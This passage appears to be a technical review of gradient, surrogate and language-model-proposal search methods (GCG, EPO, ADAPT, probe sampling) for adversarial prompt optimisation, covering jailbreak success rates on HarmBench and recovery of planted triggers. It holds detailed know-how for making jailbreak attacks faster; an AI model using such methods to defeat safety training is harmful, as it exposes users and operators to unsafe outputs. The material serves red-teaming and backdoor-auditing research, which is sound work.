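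With all three candidates on the shortlist and in the batch, the program computes their true losses and chooses 0.9. The bad ranking wastes only the computation spent on testing e = 3.

With a shortlist of two, the program tests 3 and 1.2 and moves to 1.2. The slope there is +0.4, so the estimated loss is now lower for smaller values. The new shortlist contains 0 and 0.9. The program checks the true loss of both, rejects 0, and moves to 0.9, the best token, one round late.

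With a shortlist of one, the program tests only e = 3 and moves there, because it follows GCG's rule of keeping the best variant in the batch. The slope at e = 3 is +4, so the estimated loss is lowest for the candidate farthest to the left, which is the original token at 0. The search moves back to 0 and repeats the cycle forever. If it accepted only improvements, it would stay at 0. Either way, it never tries 0.9 or 1.2, both of which would remove at least 96% of the loss.

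The true-loss check corrects misranking only within the shortlist, because tokens outside it aren't checked. In a real search the gradient changes after every edit, so an excluded token often gets another chance to be shortlisted, as 0.9 did with the shortlist of two. That does not help if the estimate undervalues the same kind of token at every step.

### Measuring the estimate

While developing ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues measured how well the estimate predicts real improvements. They used 50 internal features of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to cover the full range of difficulty. GCG had optimised six prompts for each feature in an earlier benchmark. They took the two that ended with the highest and lowest activation and went back to versions saved during optimisation. From these they generated 128 new candidates. Half came from the gradient shortlist, which they widened to the top 1,024 tokens.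 The other half came from the model's own predictions for the position being changed, limited to the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. They recorded which candidates raised the activation and where the estimate had ranked them.

Within the shortlist of 1,024 tokens, those near the bottom were almost as likely to help as those near the top. But the improvements varied in size, and the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Suppose ten tokens in the top quarter of a shortlist raise the activation, nine by 0.1 and one by 5, and ten tokens in the bottom quarter raise it by 0.1 each. Both quarters contain ten improvements, but the total gain is 5.9 in the top quarter and 1.0 in the bottom quarter.

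For GCG, total gain matters more than the count, because a greedy search keeps only the best variant in each batch. A few very good candidates can make a ranking useful even if it is otherwise close to noise. Step 3 gives every shortlisted token at a position the same chance of being drawn. The result suggests drawing more often from the best ranks, which should find the large gains sooner but would try fewer different tokens.

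Among candidates from the model's own predictions, many of the improvements again had the best gradient ranks, but there was a second peak at the very worst ranks, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. The improvements with middling ranks were spread nearly evenly. GCG would almost never try the tokens in the second peak, even where a comma or a line break would raise the activation.

Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and found more of the improvements among the better-ranked tokens. This is good evidence that the estimate carries some information. If the estimate separates broad groups of tokens but not close neighbours, this finding is consistent with the flat result inside the shortlist. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even rank 1,024 is in the top 0.4%. The uniform sample did not show the peak at the bottom, presumably because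 punctuation makes up a small part of the vocabulary but a large part of a model's next-token predictions.

These measurements concern single edits. To see how much a whole run depends on chance, Cardoso and colleagues took 50 features, weighted towards difficult ones, and ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. Among runs from the same start, the median gap between the best and the worst was 20% of the highest activation found in a text dataset. Starting from a prompt written by the model led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. They had picked these two prompts because one had done best and the other worst in their benchmark, so a typical pair would probably differ less. A tester who compares two search methods on one run each could easily mistake variation between runs for a real difference between the methods.

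### Searching with random candidates

The most direct way to test how much the gradient helps is to remove it and keep everything else, including the check of each candidate's true loss. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that GCG did not significantly outperform a greedy search over randomly chosen token replacements when both had the same starting points, number of rounds and batch size.

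Stambler made a similar comparison on harmless tasks. Besides the logic puzzles, he used short forms with two to ten options for each blank. A Qwen model scored each completed answer, and the search changed one or two blanks at a time, testing four changes in each of eight rounds. One version picked its changes at random, another followed the gradient, and a third used the model's ranking of the options for each blank, produced before the search began.

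| Task and model | Random changes | Gradient-chosen changes | Changes from the initial ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 27B | 7 of 128 (0.51 s) | 10 of 128 (1.27 s) | 12 of 128 (0.51 s) |
| Forms, 27B | 54 of 68 (0.66 s) | 53 of 68 (1.39 s) | 58 of 68 (0.66 s) |
| Puzzles, 9B | 11 of 128 (0.19 s) | 7 of 128 (0.76 s) | 8 of 128 (0.19 s) |
| Forms, 9B | 17 of 68 (0.25 s) | 19 of 68 (0.78 s) | 18 of 68 (0.25 s) |

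The figures are the number of tasks with every blank correct and the average time per task. Search with the gradient solved more tasks than random changes in two settings and fewer in the other two, and it took 2.1 to 4.0 times as long. The differences in tasks solved are all small enough to be due to chance. The initial ranking did at least as well as the gradient overall and added no time to the search.

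Stambler also checked whether the gradient at the starting answer pointed towards the correct option for each blank. On the forms, it did for 50.5% of the blanks with the larger model and 56.0% with the smaller one. He notes that a model may rank the right complete answer highest and still have unhelpful gradients between mixtures of answers.

This experiment is weaker evidence about token search than the table might suggest, because with ten options or fewer per blank, the gradient has little to narrow down. A token search has to choose among tens of thousands. The usefulness of a gradient may also depend on training. In unpublished work that Stambler mentions, a 4B model fine-tuned to score answers solved 94.5% of 289 new puzzles when the search used gradients and 75.1% when it did not.

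### Replacing the gradient with a prediction

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, keep the gradient's role in the search but do not compute it. As a model reads an input, it produces intermediate results called hidden states. Ciosek and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the hidden states at one layer, which removes the need for a backward pass:

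ĝ = A h + b,

where h is the hidden state and A and b come from a regression on earlier examples. For their GCG experiments they ran ordinary GCG on 80 prompts for 25 rounds and saved the input at the start and after each round. They then added seven variants of each saved input, every one with a single random token change, which gave 16,640 training examples. The predicted gradient decides only which tokens go on the shortlist. The program still computes the true loss of every candidate in the batch.

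Success rates were about the same with predicted gradients as with exact ones. On the HarmBench set of test prompts, they were 4.4% versus 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, 50.9% versus 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% versus 17.2% on Llama-2-7B. These differences are well within the margin of error. The version with predicted gradients ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

Ciosek and colleagues also tried the predicted gradient in attacks that shift the embeddings directly, without choosing tokens or checking candidates against the true loss. The less accurate gradient usually made these attacks less successful. With a single step, the success rate on HarmBench fell from 12.6% to 6.8% on Qwen3-4B and from 24.5% to 11.6% on Qwen2.5-3B. With ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 72.1% to 18.7%. They suspect that errors build up from one step to the next. The contrast with GCG suggests that checking candidates against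 the true loss compensates for much of the error in the gradient, although the two kinds of attack differ in other ways too.

A closer match to the exact gradient did not reliably give better results. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, a predictor fitted to a different set of prompts had a lower cosine similarity to the exact gradient than one fitted to the same kind of prompts (0.33 against 0.39), but a higher success rate (20.7% against 12.6%). The exact gradient had a success rate of only 6.1%. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it may not be the best guide to larger ones.

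The predicted gradient is a surrogate for another surrogate, and unlike the token-gradient estimate, it has to be fitted. Ciosek and colleagues say that a new model, layer, objective or type of prompt may require fitting it again. For one of their embedding attacks, fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the time saved made up for this only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked examples.

### How much to rely on the gradient

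The GCG result has two possible explanations. The predicted gradient may be good enough to produce a useful shortlist, or almost any shortlist of tokens might work as well. Ciosek and colleagues include a random baseline, but it inserts one random string per prompt and never searches. Its low success rates show that the search achieves something, but not that either gradient contributes to it. A search that chose candidates at random and checked their true loss would distinguish between these explanations. *TROPT* makes such controls easier to run because it covers 14 methods, including GCG, gradient-free variants of it and plain random search, under the same loss, input length and type of starting point.

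Random candidates can match GCG even though the best gradient ranks account for so much of the gain, possibly because the batch is large. If one replacement in a hundred lowers the loss, a random batch of 512 contains about five improvements on average, and the chance of finding none is only 0.6%. If one in ten thousand does, a random batch has only about a 5% chance of containing an improvement. A good shortlist should therefore matter most when improvements are rare, as they typically are late in a search. Early on, a large batch can make a poor ranking perform about as well as a good one.

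Suppose exactly one of the 640,000 one-token variants sets off a planted trigger. A random batch has a 0.08% chance of including it. If the gradient puts that variant on the shortlist, a batch drawn from the shortlist has a 10% chance, about 125 times as high. If the gradient leaves it off, the chance is zero until the shortlist changes. A shortlist can therefore miss most of the useful replacements and still beat random choice on average, but it is likely to do worse than random choice at finding any kind of token that the estimate consistently undervalues.

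The objective probably matters too. Cardoso and colleagues measured activations inside the model, and GCG did better on features in early layers than in late ones. This makes sense, because a first-order estimate should become less accurate as more layers separate the input from the quantity being estimated. The probability of a whole reply depends on every layer and on several output tokens, so good results on early features are weak evidence of how well the gradient will work for that objective.

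The evidence supports using the gradient to select some of a hybrid's candidates, but not all of them. Part of each batch can come from the target model's own predictions, which supply the punctuation and formatting tokens that the gradient shortlist leaves out, and another part can be random. The program should also record the source and gradient rank of each replacement it accepts. If random candidates' share of accepted replacements matches their share of the batch, the gradient is adding little for that target and objective.

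Whether the gradient is worth computing depends on how much computation it adds. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass, so with 512 tests per round the gradient should add less than 1% to the total. With four tests per round, as in Stambler's experiment, it makes up a large share of the total. The speed-up that Ciosek and colleagues measured is much larger than 1%, which suggests that implementation details also matter, so a tester should time the search with and without the gradient and compare the two at equal running time instead of an equal number of rounds.

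## When to trust a cheap prediction of a candidate's score

Even with a gradient shortlist, the target model has to score hundreds of candidates in every round, and a surrogate could do much of that scoring. Relying more on the surrogate saves more time but makes the search more likely to settle on a false optimum.

### How a search ends up at a false optimum

In *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) ran evolutionary searches on approximations of two standard test functions. The searches converged on wrong answers when the approximation had false optima. In one experiment described in Honda Research Institute Europe's patent on the same method, *Approximate fitness functions*, the researchers trained a small neural network to approximate the two-variable Ackley function, a funnel covered in small dips with its lowest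 point at (0, 0). The 600 training points came from an earlier search on the true function, so they covered the space unevenly. The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and a search that used only its predictions ended there. With the function's usual constants, the true value at that point is about 8.8, compared with 0 at the real minimum.

Adding 150 random training points removed the false minimum, but the same remedy failed with twelve variables. The researchers added 450 random points to 1,000 others, and the network fitted its training data well, but the search still converged on the wrong answer. In twelve dimensions, a grid with only two values per variable already has 4,096 points, so 450 points leave most of the space empty. A twelve-token prompt has tens of thousands of possible values at each position. A surrogate's good fit to candidates already tested is therefore weak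 evidence that it will predict new ones well.

Jin and colleagues propose continuing to mix true evaluations into the search. On the twelve-variable Ackley function, each generation had twelve new candidates. When the program chose candidates to check at random, it had to check at least nine per generation for the search to converge correctly. Checking the candidates with the best predictions worked much better. If the program also retrained the network on the new true scores, checking about half of the candidates was enough to find a good solution. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, also report that searches consistently converged correctly when more than 50% of evaluations were true. They mention another method, which groups similar candidates and checks one from each group, for which 30% was usually enough.

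### Three ways to mix in true scores

In pre-selection, the program creates more candidates than it will test, rejects those with poor surrogate scores, and runs the true evaluation on the rest. It can keep only candidates that have a true score. GCG works this way, using the token-gradient estimate as its surrogate.

Individual-based control uses true scores for some members of a generation and predicted scores for the rest. All of them compete for survival, so a candidate that the surrogate overrates can displace a better one.

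Generation-based control scores whole generations of candidates with the surrogate and uses the true evaluation only at intervals. For example, a red-teaming search might edit a prompt for 30 rounds on a small open model before trying the result on the target.

The interval can vary. Jin warns that a fixed interval can make the search oscillate strongly, because a surrogate's accuracy may change a great deal during a run. The method in the patent compares the latest true scores with the surrogate's predictions and schedules more true evaluations if the error was large. It measures the error only around the current population, because estimating accuracy over the whole space is very difficult. This local measure is usually sufficient because evolutionary searches mostly take small steps.

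### How accurate the surrogate has to be

It is hard to tell how much accuracy matters by comparing real surrogates, because they usually differ in other ways too. To isolate its effect, Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, built an artificial surrogate whose accuracy they could set. It compares two candidates using their true scores, then reverses the result with a fixed probability. At an accuracy of 0.7, it reverses 30% of results, and at 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss. The true scores it uses did not count towards the search's budget.

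Hanawa and colleagues tested six functions from a 2015 competition: two with a single valley, two with many local minima, and two composed of several simpler functions. Each function had a version with 10 variables and one with 30. Every search had a population of 40 and a budget of 2,000 true evaluations, and they ran each setting 21 times. The three strategies worked as follows:

- Pre-selection compared each new candidate with its parent and ran the true evaluation only if the surrogate predicted an improvement. The candidate replaced its parent only if its true score was better.
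- Individual-based control sorted parents and new candidates with the surrogate, truly evaluated the best 20, and kept the best 40 overall.
- Generation-based control ran 30 generations on the surrogate, then truly evaluated the one candidate with the best prediction.

With pre-selection, an accuracy of 0.5 gave about the same results as using no surrogate, and results improved steadily as accuracy rose. A coin toss does no harm here because new candidates cost nothing in this experiment. It throws away half of them at random, and every true evaluation still goes to a typical candidate. If a share q of new candidates are better than their parents, and the surrogate has accuracy p, the share of better ones among those it lets through is

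qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

If one candidate in ten is better than its parent, the share of better candidates among those the filter accepts is 10% when the prediction's accuracy is 0.5, 21% at 0.7 and 50% at 0.9. A hybrid has to run its proposer to write each candidate, so filtering those candidates at random would be worse than not filtering them.

Generation-based control with a surrogate accuracy of 0.5 usually did worse than using no surrogate. In 30 variables, the only exception was one of the single-valley functions. The program creates 1,200 candidates for each one it actually evaluates, so if it selects among them at random, 30 generations of selection produce only drift. The same ratio is a great advantage once the surrogate is right somewhat more often than chance. Generation-based control did far better at 0.6 than at 0.5, but improved little above 0.8. Individual-based control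 levelled off at about 0.7, and at 0.5 its results on most functions did not differ significantly from those without a surrogate.

Hanawa and colleagues recommend individual-based control for accuracies from 0.50 to 0.56, generation-based control from 0.57 to 0.99, and pre-selection at 1.0. These boundaries are approximate. Generation-based control overtook individual-based control at 0.51 on one function, 0.53 on another and 0.55 on a third, and on two of the others it only drew level. At an accuracy of 1.0, pre-selection beat generation-based control on three of the six functions. The two ends of the scale also matter little in practice, because a surrogate that is right 53% of the time offers a tester little benefit, and a perfect one would make the true evaluation unnecessary.

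### When errors help

A surrogate that made some errors often did better than a perfect one. With generation-based control in 30 variables, the best average result came at an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.9 on five of the six functions. Most of these advantages were too small to be significant, though Hanawa and colleagues single out one function with many local minima as an exception. They attribute the effect to variety among the candidates. In individual-based and generation-based control, a wrong comparison can let a worse candidate survive, and its descendants may lead the search out of a local minimum. Pre-selection doesn't have this benefit, because the true evaluation identifies every candidate that is worse than its parent.

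Ong, Zhou and Lim (2006) named the two effects of surrogate error "curse" and "blessing" in *Curse and Blessing of Uncertainty in Evolutionary Algorithm Using Approximation*. Lim's thesis, *Evolutionary Optimization for Computationally Expensive Problems* (2009), defines the curse as a search that stalls or converges on a false optimum because the surrogate is inaccurate. His example is a flexible curve that passes exactly through a few samples but dips too low between them. The blessing occurs when a search makes more progress with the surrogate than it would with the true function, which can happen if the surrogate smooths away local minima.

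A surrogate can predict the wrong loss at every position and still help a search. For example, suppose a search can move one step left or right along seven positions, and lower losses are better.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Straight-line surrogate | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

A search that starts at position 0 and follows the true loss stops at position 1, because both neighbours are worse. The best-fitting straight line is off by about one unit at every position, but it slopes downwards all the way. A search that follows this line reaches position 6, where the true loss is 3. One step using true losses then reaches the best position, 5.

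The same smoothing would be harmful if the loss were 5 at every position except one, where it was 0, because the line would be almost flat and would usually miss the exception. Planted passwords tend to produce losses like this, so a smooth surrogate is a poor choice for finding them.

Lim argues that it is almost impossible to know in advance which type of surrogate will suit a problem, and runs two local searches at once. One uses a smooth surrogate, and the other uses a weighted average of several surrogates, with less weight on those with larger measured errors. For three surrogates with errors of 1, 2 and 3, his formula gives weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. This averaging reduces errors that differ between surrogates, but it can't remove an error they all share.

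### Errors that repeat

Jin and Branke distinguish a noisy score from a surrogate's prediction. A judge model that rates a fresh reply each time may give an input a 4, then a 7, then a 5. Averaging 100 independent ratings reduces the random error to a tenth. A trained surrogate gives the same prediction every time for the same input, so averaging repeated predictions doesn't reduce its error. Its errors are also systematic, meaning that they don't average out to zero, and correcting them requires the true evaluation.

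Hanawa and colleagues' artificial surrogate draws a new random error for every comparison, which limits how far their results apply to trained surrogates. Suppose candidate B is worse than candidate A and the accuracy is 0.7. B has a 30% chance of winning one comparison, but only a 0.2% chance of winning five in a row. A trained surrogate that ranks B higher once will do so all five times. Generation-based control probably gains most from the random errors because it makes so many comparisons between true evaluations. The range from 0.57 to 0.99 is therefore likely to be too optimistic for real surrogates. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in practice varies across the search space and usually improves during a run, which their artificial surrogate does not reproduce.

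Experiments with trained surrogates favour pre-selection. In *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks*, Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff (2005) compared it with three methods that let candidates survive based on predicted scores. They used three functions of ten variables, with 1,200 true evaluations and 20 runs each. On the Ackley function, pre-selection beat the search without a surrogate in almost every run, while the other methods' results varied widely. On another function, none of the methods improved the search significantly when the neural network's structure was fixed. They concluded that pre-selection was the most stable of the four methods, but they did not test generation-based control.

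Pre-selection is therefore the safer default for red-teaming. A wrong prediction can waste a run of the target model or reject a good candidate, but a bad candidate cannot stay in the search because of its predicted score alone.

### Filtering candidates with a small model

Probe sampling, the small-model filter that Zhao and colleagues added to GCG in 2024, is a form of pre-selection. In the main experiments the small model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and one of the targets was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. GCG creates 512 candidates per round as usual, and the method then takes five steps:

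1. The small model computes the loss of all 512 candidates.
2. The program picks 32 of them at random, and the target model computes their true losses.
3. The program ranks these 32 candidates by each model's losses and calculates the rank correlation between the two orders, α.
4. It keeps the (1 − α) × 512/8 candidates that the small model rates best, or one candidate if the formula gives less than one, and the target computes their true losses.
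5. It continues with the candidate that has the lowest true loss, whether that candidate comes from step 2 or step 4.

The number of true evaluations depends on how well the two models currently agree, much as in the adaptive method of Jin and colleagues. A check with only five candidates shows how the calculation works.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by target model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
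| Rank by small model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For k candidates with rank differences d, the rank correlation is

α = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)).

The squared differences add up to 4, so α = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The program would keep 0.2 × 64 = 12.8 candidates, which the published code rounds down to 12. With no correlation, it would keep all 64. The paper's formula has a 3 where this one has a 6, which would give α = 0.9 and leave only 6 candidates. The published code uses the ordinary coefficient, so a tester who reimplements the method should follow the code.

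Five candidates are too few to show whether a small model's ranking can be trusted. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a small model that ranked at random would reach that level 7% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the search succeeded on 64% of prompts with random samples of 8 candidates, 72% with 16 and 85% with 32, and larger samples added almost nothing. They counted a search as successful if the target's reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals, which they admit is an imperfect measure.

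With GPT-2 as the filter, α averaged 0.45. The target therefore scored about 67 candidates per round instead of 512, and the time per round fell from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. The filter also made AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm for readable prompts, run 2.3 times as fast with almost the same success rate (55.9% against 56.2%).

The success rate with Llama 2 also rose, from 69% to 81% on the test prompts and from 66% to 85% on a separate validation set. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the filter adds useful randomness to a greedy search, which would be a case of the blessing of uncertainty. But one of their results is hard to reconcile with this. When they enlarged the random sample to all 512 candidates, the target model scored the whole batch, so the program should have chosen the same candidate as plain GCG, yet it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 66% for plain GCG. Something other than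 the filter must explain that gap, such as different implementations or chance variation between runs. The evidence for the speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for a higher success rate.

The benefit of adapting to α is also unclear. The adaptive rule had a success rate of 85%, compared with 81% when always keeping 64 candidates, but with only 100 prompts this difference could easily be due to chance. The adaptive rule was somewhat faster, taking 2.6 seconds per round instead of 3.0. Sampling error alone could explain why α varied between batches, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that the models' agreement really changes. The standard deviation of α was 0.11, and random samples of 32 would give a standard deviation of about 0.15 even if the true correlation were 0.45 in every batch.

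In a later comparison, *Claudini* (2026), tuning GCG helped considerably more than filtering candidates with probe sampling. Plain GCG has an average score of 4.43 across five settings, where lower is better, compared with 4.10 for probe sampling and 3.26 for automatically tuned GCG. *TACS* (2026) uses a learned model more cautiously. The target still computes the true loss of every candidate, and the learned model only adjusts which one the search keeps. Until that model has seen enough examples, the search takes the candidate with the lowest loss. The method saves no target runs, but a bad prediction never leaves a candidate untested.

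### What rank agreement leaves out

Zhao and colleagues tried seven small models as filters for Llama 2. The models that agreed most with Llama 2 tended to give the worst results.

| Small model | Average α | Candidates kept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShearedLlama | 0.35 | about 42 | 91% |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | about 35 | 85% |
| BART | 0.46 | about 35 | 76% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.51 | about 31 | 81% |
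| Phi | 0.52 | about 31 | 82% |
| TinyLlama | 0.52 | about 31 | 72% |
| Flan-T5 | 0.61 | about 25 | 57% |

Across the seven models, the rank correlation between α and the success rate is about −0.8. This may be partly because a higher α makes the program keep fewer candidates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ShearedLlama did best because it is a pruned version of Llama 2, but this does not explain why its measured agreement was the lowest.

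Another possible reason is that α measures agreement over the whole list, while GCG needs only the best candidate. If five candidates have true ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a small model that ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 has a correlation of 0.7, but a program that keeps the model's top two discards the best candidate. A model that ranks them 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 has a correlation of zero and puts the best candidate first. A more useful check would be to score a complete batch with the target occasionally and see whether the filter would have kept the best candidate. Doing this every 50 rounds would add an average of about 10 target runs per round to the usual 67.

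A hybrid has a further problem because its candidates come from different sources. Zhao and colleagues justify the random sample on the grounds that all candidates in a GCG batch differ from one input by a single token, so the two models' agreement on a few should predict their agreement on the rest. A proposer's candidates can differ much more. Suppose half of a batch comes from a proposer and half from token edits, and both models give every proposal a lower loss than every edit. Even if the small model orders the candidates within each half at random, the correlation over the whole batch will be about 0.75. The program would then keep only 16 candidates, all of them proposals chosen no better than at random. Measuring α separately for each source avoids this.

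A small model can agree with the target on ordinary candidates and still be systematically wrong about rare ones. For example, a small model without a planted trigger can't be expected to rank candidates containing that trigger higher. Suppose one candidate in a batch of 512 sets off the trigger, the small model ranks it at random, and α is 0.8. The target will score 32 random candidates and the 12 that the filter keeps, so it has about an 8% chance of testing the right one. Testing 44 candidates at random would give about the same chance. The same problem applies to any failure that the target does not share with the small model. A tester can measure the effect by planting a trigger in the target alone, then comparing how often the search recovers it with and without the filter, using the same number of target runs.

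## Where language-model proposals enter the search

A language model can propose candidates at several points. It can write the starting texts for gradient search, rewrite whole prompts at intervals, or keep a few useful tokens and rewrite the text around them. It can also suggest single tokens during the search, or learn from a large set of examples before the search begins.

| Entry point | What speaks for it | What it needs |
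|---|---|---|
| Starting texts | Gradient search begins in a better region | Several starts, since results vary between runs |
| Rewriting prompts at intervals | Many tokens can change together | A proposer that can infer a pattern from examples |
| Refilling around fixed tokens | The most effective tokens survive the rewrite | A separate score for each token |
| Single-token suggestions | Tokens that the gradient undervalues get a chance | Only the target model's own predictions |
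| Training in advance | New candidates take seconds | Many earlier finds, or many prompts with their replies |

Two groups have published hybrid methods for raising feature activation. Both use Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) as a reference point, but their comparisons seem to contradict each other.

### How EPO works

Thompson and colleagues designed EPO to run gradient search on eight prompts at once. In each round, the program lists the 512 most promising tokens at each position of every prompt. It then makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token replaced, and scores all 256 variants on the target model.

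Each of the eight places in the population has its own fluency weight λ and goes to the variant that scores best at that weight. Suppose the three best variants are these:

| Variant | Activation | Cross-entropy | Weights at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | Below 0.75 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0.75 to 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | Above 3 |

Four of EPO's eight weights are below 0.75, two are between 0.75 and 3, and two are above 3, so variant A fills four places, and B and C fill two each. Thompson and colleagues also tried giving every place to a different variant, but got substantially worse results.

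A population that fills up with copies can get stuck. To counter this, the program restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a fluency weight at random and keeps only the prompt that scores best at that weight. Ten rounds later, the new population is typically better than the old one at every level of fluency.

Restarts don't remove the problem. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron that responds to "for example", starting each run from different random tokens. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

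One cause is that EPO changes one token at a time, while many words are two tokens long. Suppose λ is 1 and a prompt has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 5, for a score of 0. Replacing either half of a two-token word leaves a nonsense word, which raises the cross-entropy to 6 and lowers the score to −1. Replacing both halves gives a real word with an activation of 7 and a cross-entropy of 5, for a score of 2. EPO can reach the better word only through a worse prompt, which it will usually reject, whereas a language model writes both halves together.

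EPO also improves least on simpler methods when the text must be fluent. In a test on 350 random internal directions, it reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text when all prompts were allowed, but the scan did slightly better when prompts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6. A language-model proposer should be able to fix this weakness.

### Rewriting and refilling the population

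Graham and colleagues added proposers to EPO in two ways. One is EPO-Assist, which gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 rounds. It instructs GPT-4o to write grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, keep at least one text close to the top prompt, and try different guesses about what the feature responds to. EPO-Assist then refines these texts with gradient edits. GPT-4o receives no description of the feature, so a wrong description can't mislead it the way one did when GPT-4o worked alone.

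EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model predicts only what comes next. Every 15 rounds, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to give LLaDA some grammatical structure to work with. In a 36-token prompt, it freezes nine tokens for their activation and about seven at random, and LLaDA rewrites the other 20 or so.

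This protects the tokens that activate the feature but not the preceding text, which also affects their activation. The same token can therefore activate the feature less after a rewrite. Gradient edits in later rounds may restore the lost activation.

Both hybrids reached a higher activation than plain EPO on most features, counting only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

| Hybrid | Hybrid ahead | EPO ahead | 95% interval for the hybrid's share |
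|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Assist | 57% | 38% | 47% to 66% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60% | 37% | 51% to 70% |

The interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%, so its lead could be due to chance, and the interval for EPO-Inpainting only just excludes 50%. These figures also cover fewer features than the 205, from two models, that ContextBench contains. An appendix gives the same win rates for the 102 features of Gemma 2 2B alone.

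These results also depend on the search objective, which was to maximise the highest activation at any token. When Graham and colleagues instead maximised the average activation over the whole prompt, EPO-Assist beat EPO on 48.5% of features and lost on 47.5%, which is a tie, and EPO-Inpainting beat EPO by 53.5% to 46.5%. GCG, the plain gradient search, beat all three.

The hybrids seem most useful for features that respond to many different words, such as joyful mood or programming syntax. The activations they reached rose most steeply as a feature's vocabulary widened. This fits with a proposer's ability to move between words that share a theme, whereas a gradient edit compares tokens one position at a time.

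On the story tasks, where the search rewrites a sentence to make a chosen word more likely, EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8% of stories. This win rate overstates the improvement, because EPO-Assist's acceptably fluent outputs raised the logit difference by 1.65 on average, compared with 1.80 for EPO's. EPO-Assist produced more than twice as many outputs, and 76% of them were acceptably fluent, compared with 40% of EPO's. It presumably won more stories because it had more valid attempts at each one.

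EPO-Assist's attempts also contained fewer shortcuts than EPO's. Of the 20 sampled stories that Graham and colleagues read by hand, EPO-Assist had inserted the wanted word into two and EPO into eight. Within EPO-Assist, GPT-4o was not told the wanted word and had to infer the search's target from EPO's prompts. GPT-4o working alone, with the word in its instructions, beat EPO-Assist on 83.3% of stories.

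A larger model is not necessarily a better proposer. With GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o, the stories had a mean cross-entropy of 5.4 instead of 8.5, but the logit difference improved less (1.71 against 2.18). The smaller model produced more fluent text but drifted further from EPO's prompts than GPT-4o did. Under the fluency limits, the version with the smaller model still won 60% of the time.

Graham and colleagues report planted-trigger results only for EPO and GCG, so there is no direct evidence that either hybrid recovers triggers better. A language-model proposer might help with a natural phrase such as "blooming flower", which it could write in one step, but it would help less with an arbitrary password. EPO-Inpainting also needs a score for each token, which the output logits used in the trigger searches don't supply. Graham and colleagues left it out of the story tasks for the same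 reason. The method could work with the probe they trained on the audit trigger, if that probe scores each token separately.

### Starting from the target model's own predictions

Cardoso and colleagues' hybrid method, ADAPT, uses the target model's own next-token predictions as proposals both before and during the gradient search, so it needs no second language model.

The starting texts come from a beam search. The program begins with 5,000 single tokens and keeps the 30 with the highest activation. It samples 32 possible next tokens for each sequence from the model's predictions and adds each one to a separate copy of the sequence. It then keeps the best 30 sequences and repeats until the prompts have about ten tokens. One run of the model on a sequence gives both its activation and the predictions for extending it, so the search needs no backward passes.

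ADAPT inserts tokens in the middle as well as at the end, because it measures the activation at the last token. If a feature fires on one particular word, a search that only appends would tend to repeat that word, since any other token at the end would have a low activation. Inserting tokens earlier lets the search try different words before it, which might raise the activation further.

The main search then runs for 25 rounds with ten prompts, which ADAPT divides into separate groups to keep them from converging. In each round, ADAPT chooses with equal probability between a gradient edit, which takes a token from the gradient shortlist as GCG does, and a prediction-based edit, which takes a token that the model predicts is likely at that position, given the text before it. Prediction-based edits supply useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low. They also take less computation, so ADAPT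 carries more prompts into the rounds that use them.

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, taken in equal numbers from six layers. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than beam search alone on 84.0%. GCG did better than beam search in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, while ADAPT matched or beat every other method in all six.

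ADAPT also kept most of GCG's successes, failing on very few features where GCG succeeded. Cardoso and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if it would rank among the top five of a feature's 15 strongest examples in a text dataset. Because the two methods ADAPT combines tend to fail on different features, combining them added successes without losing many.

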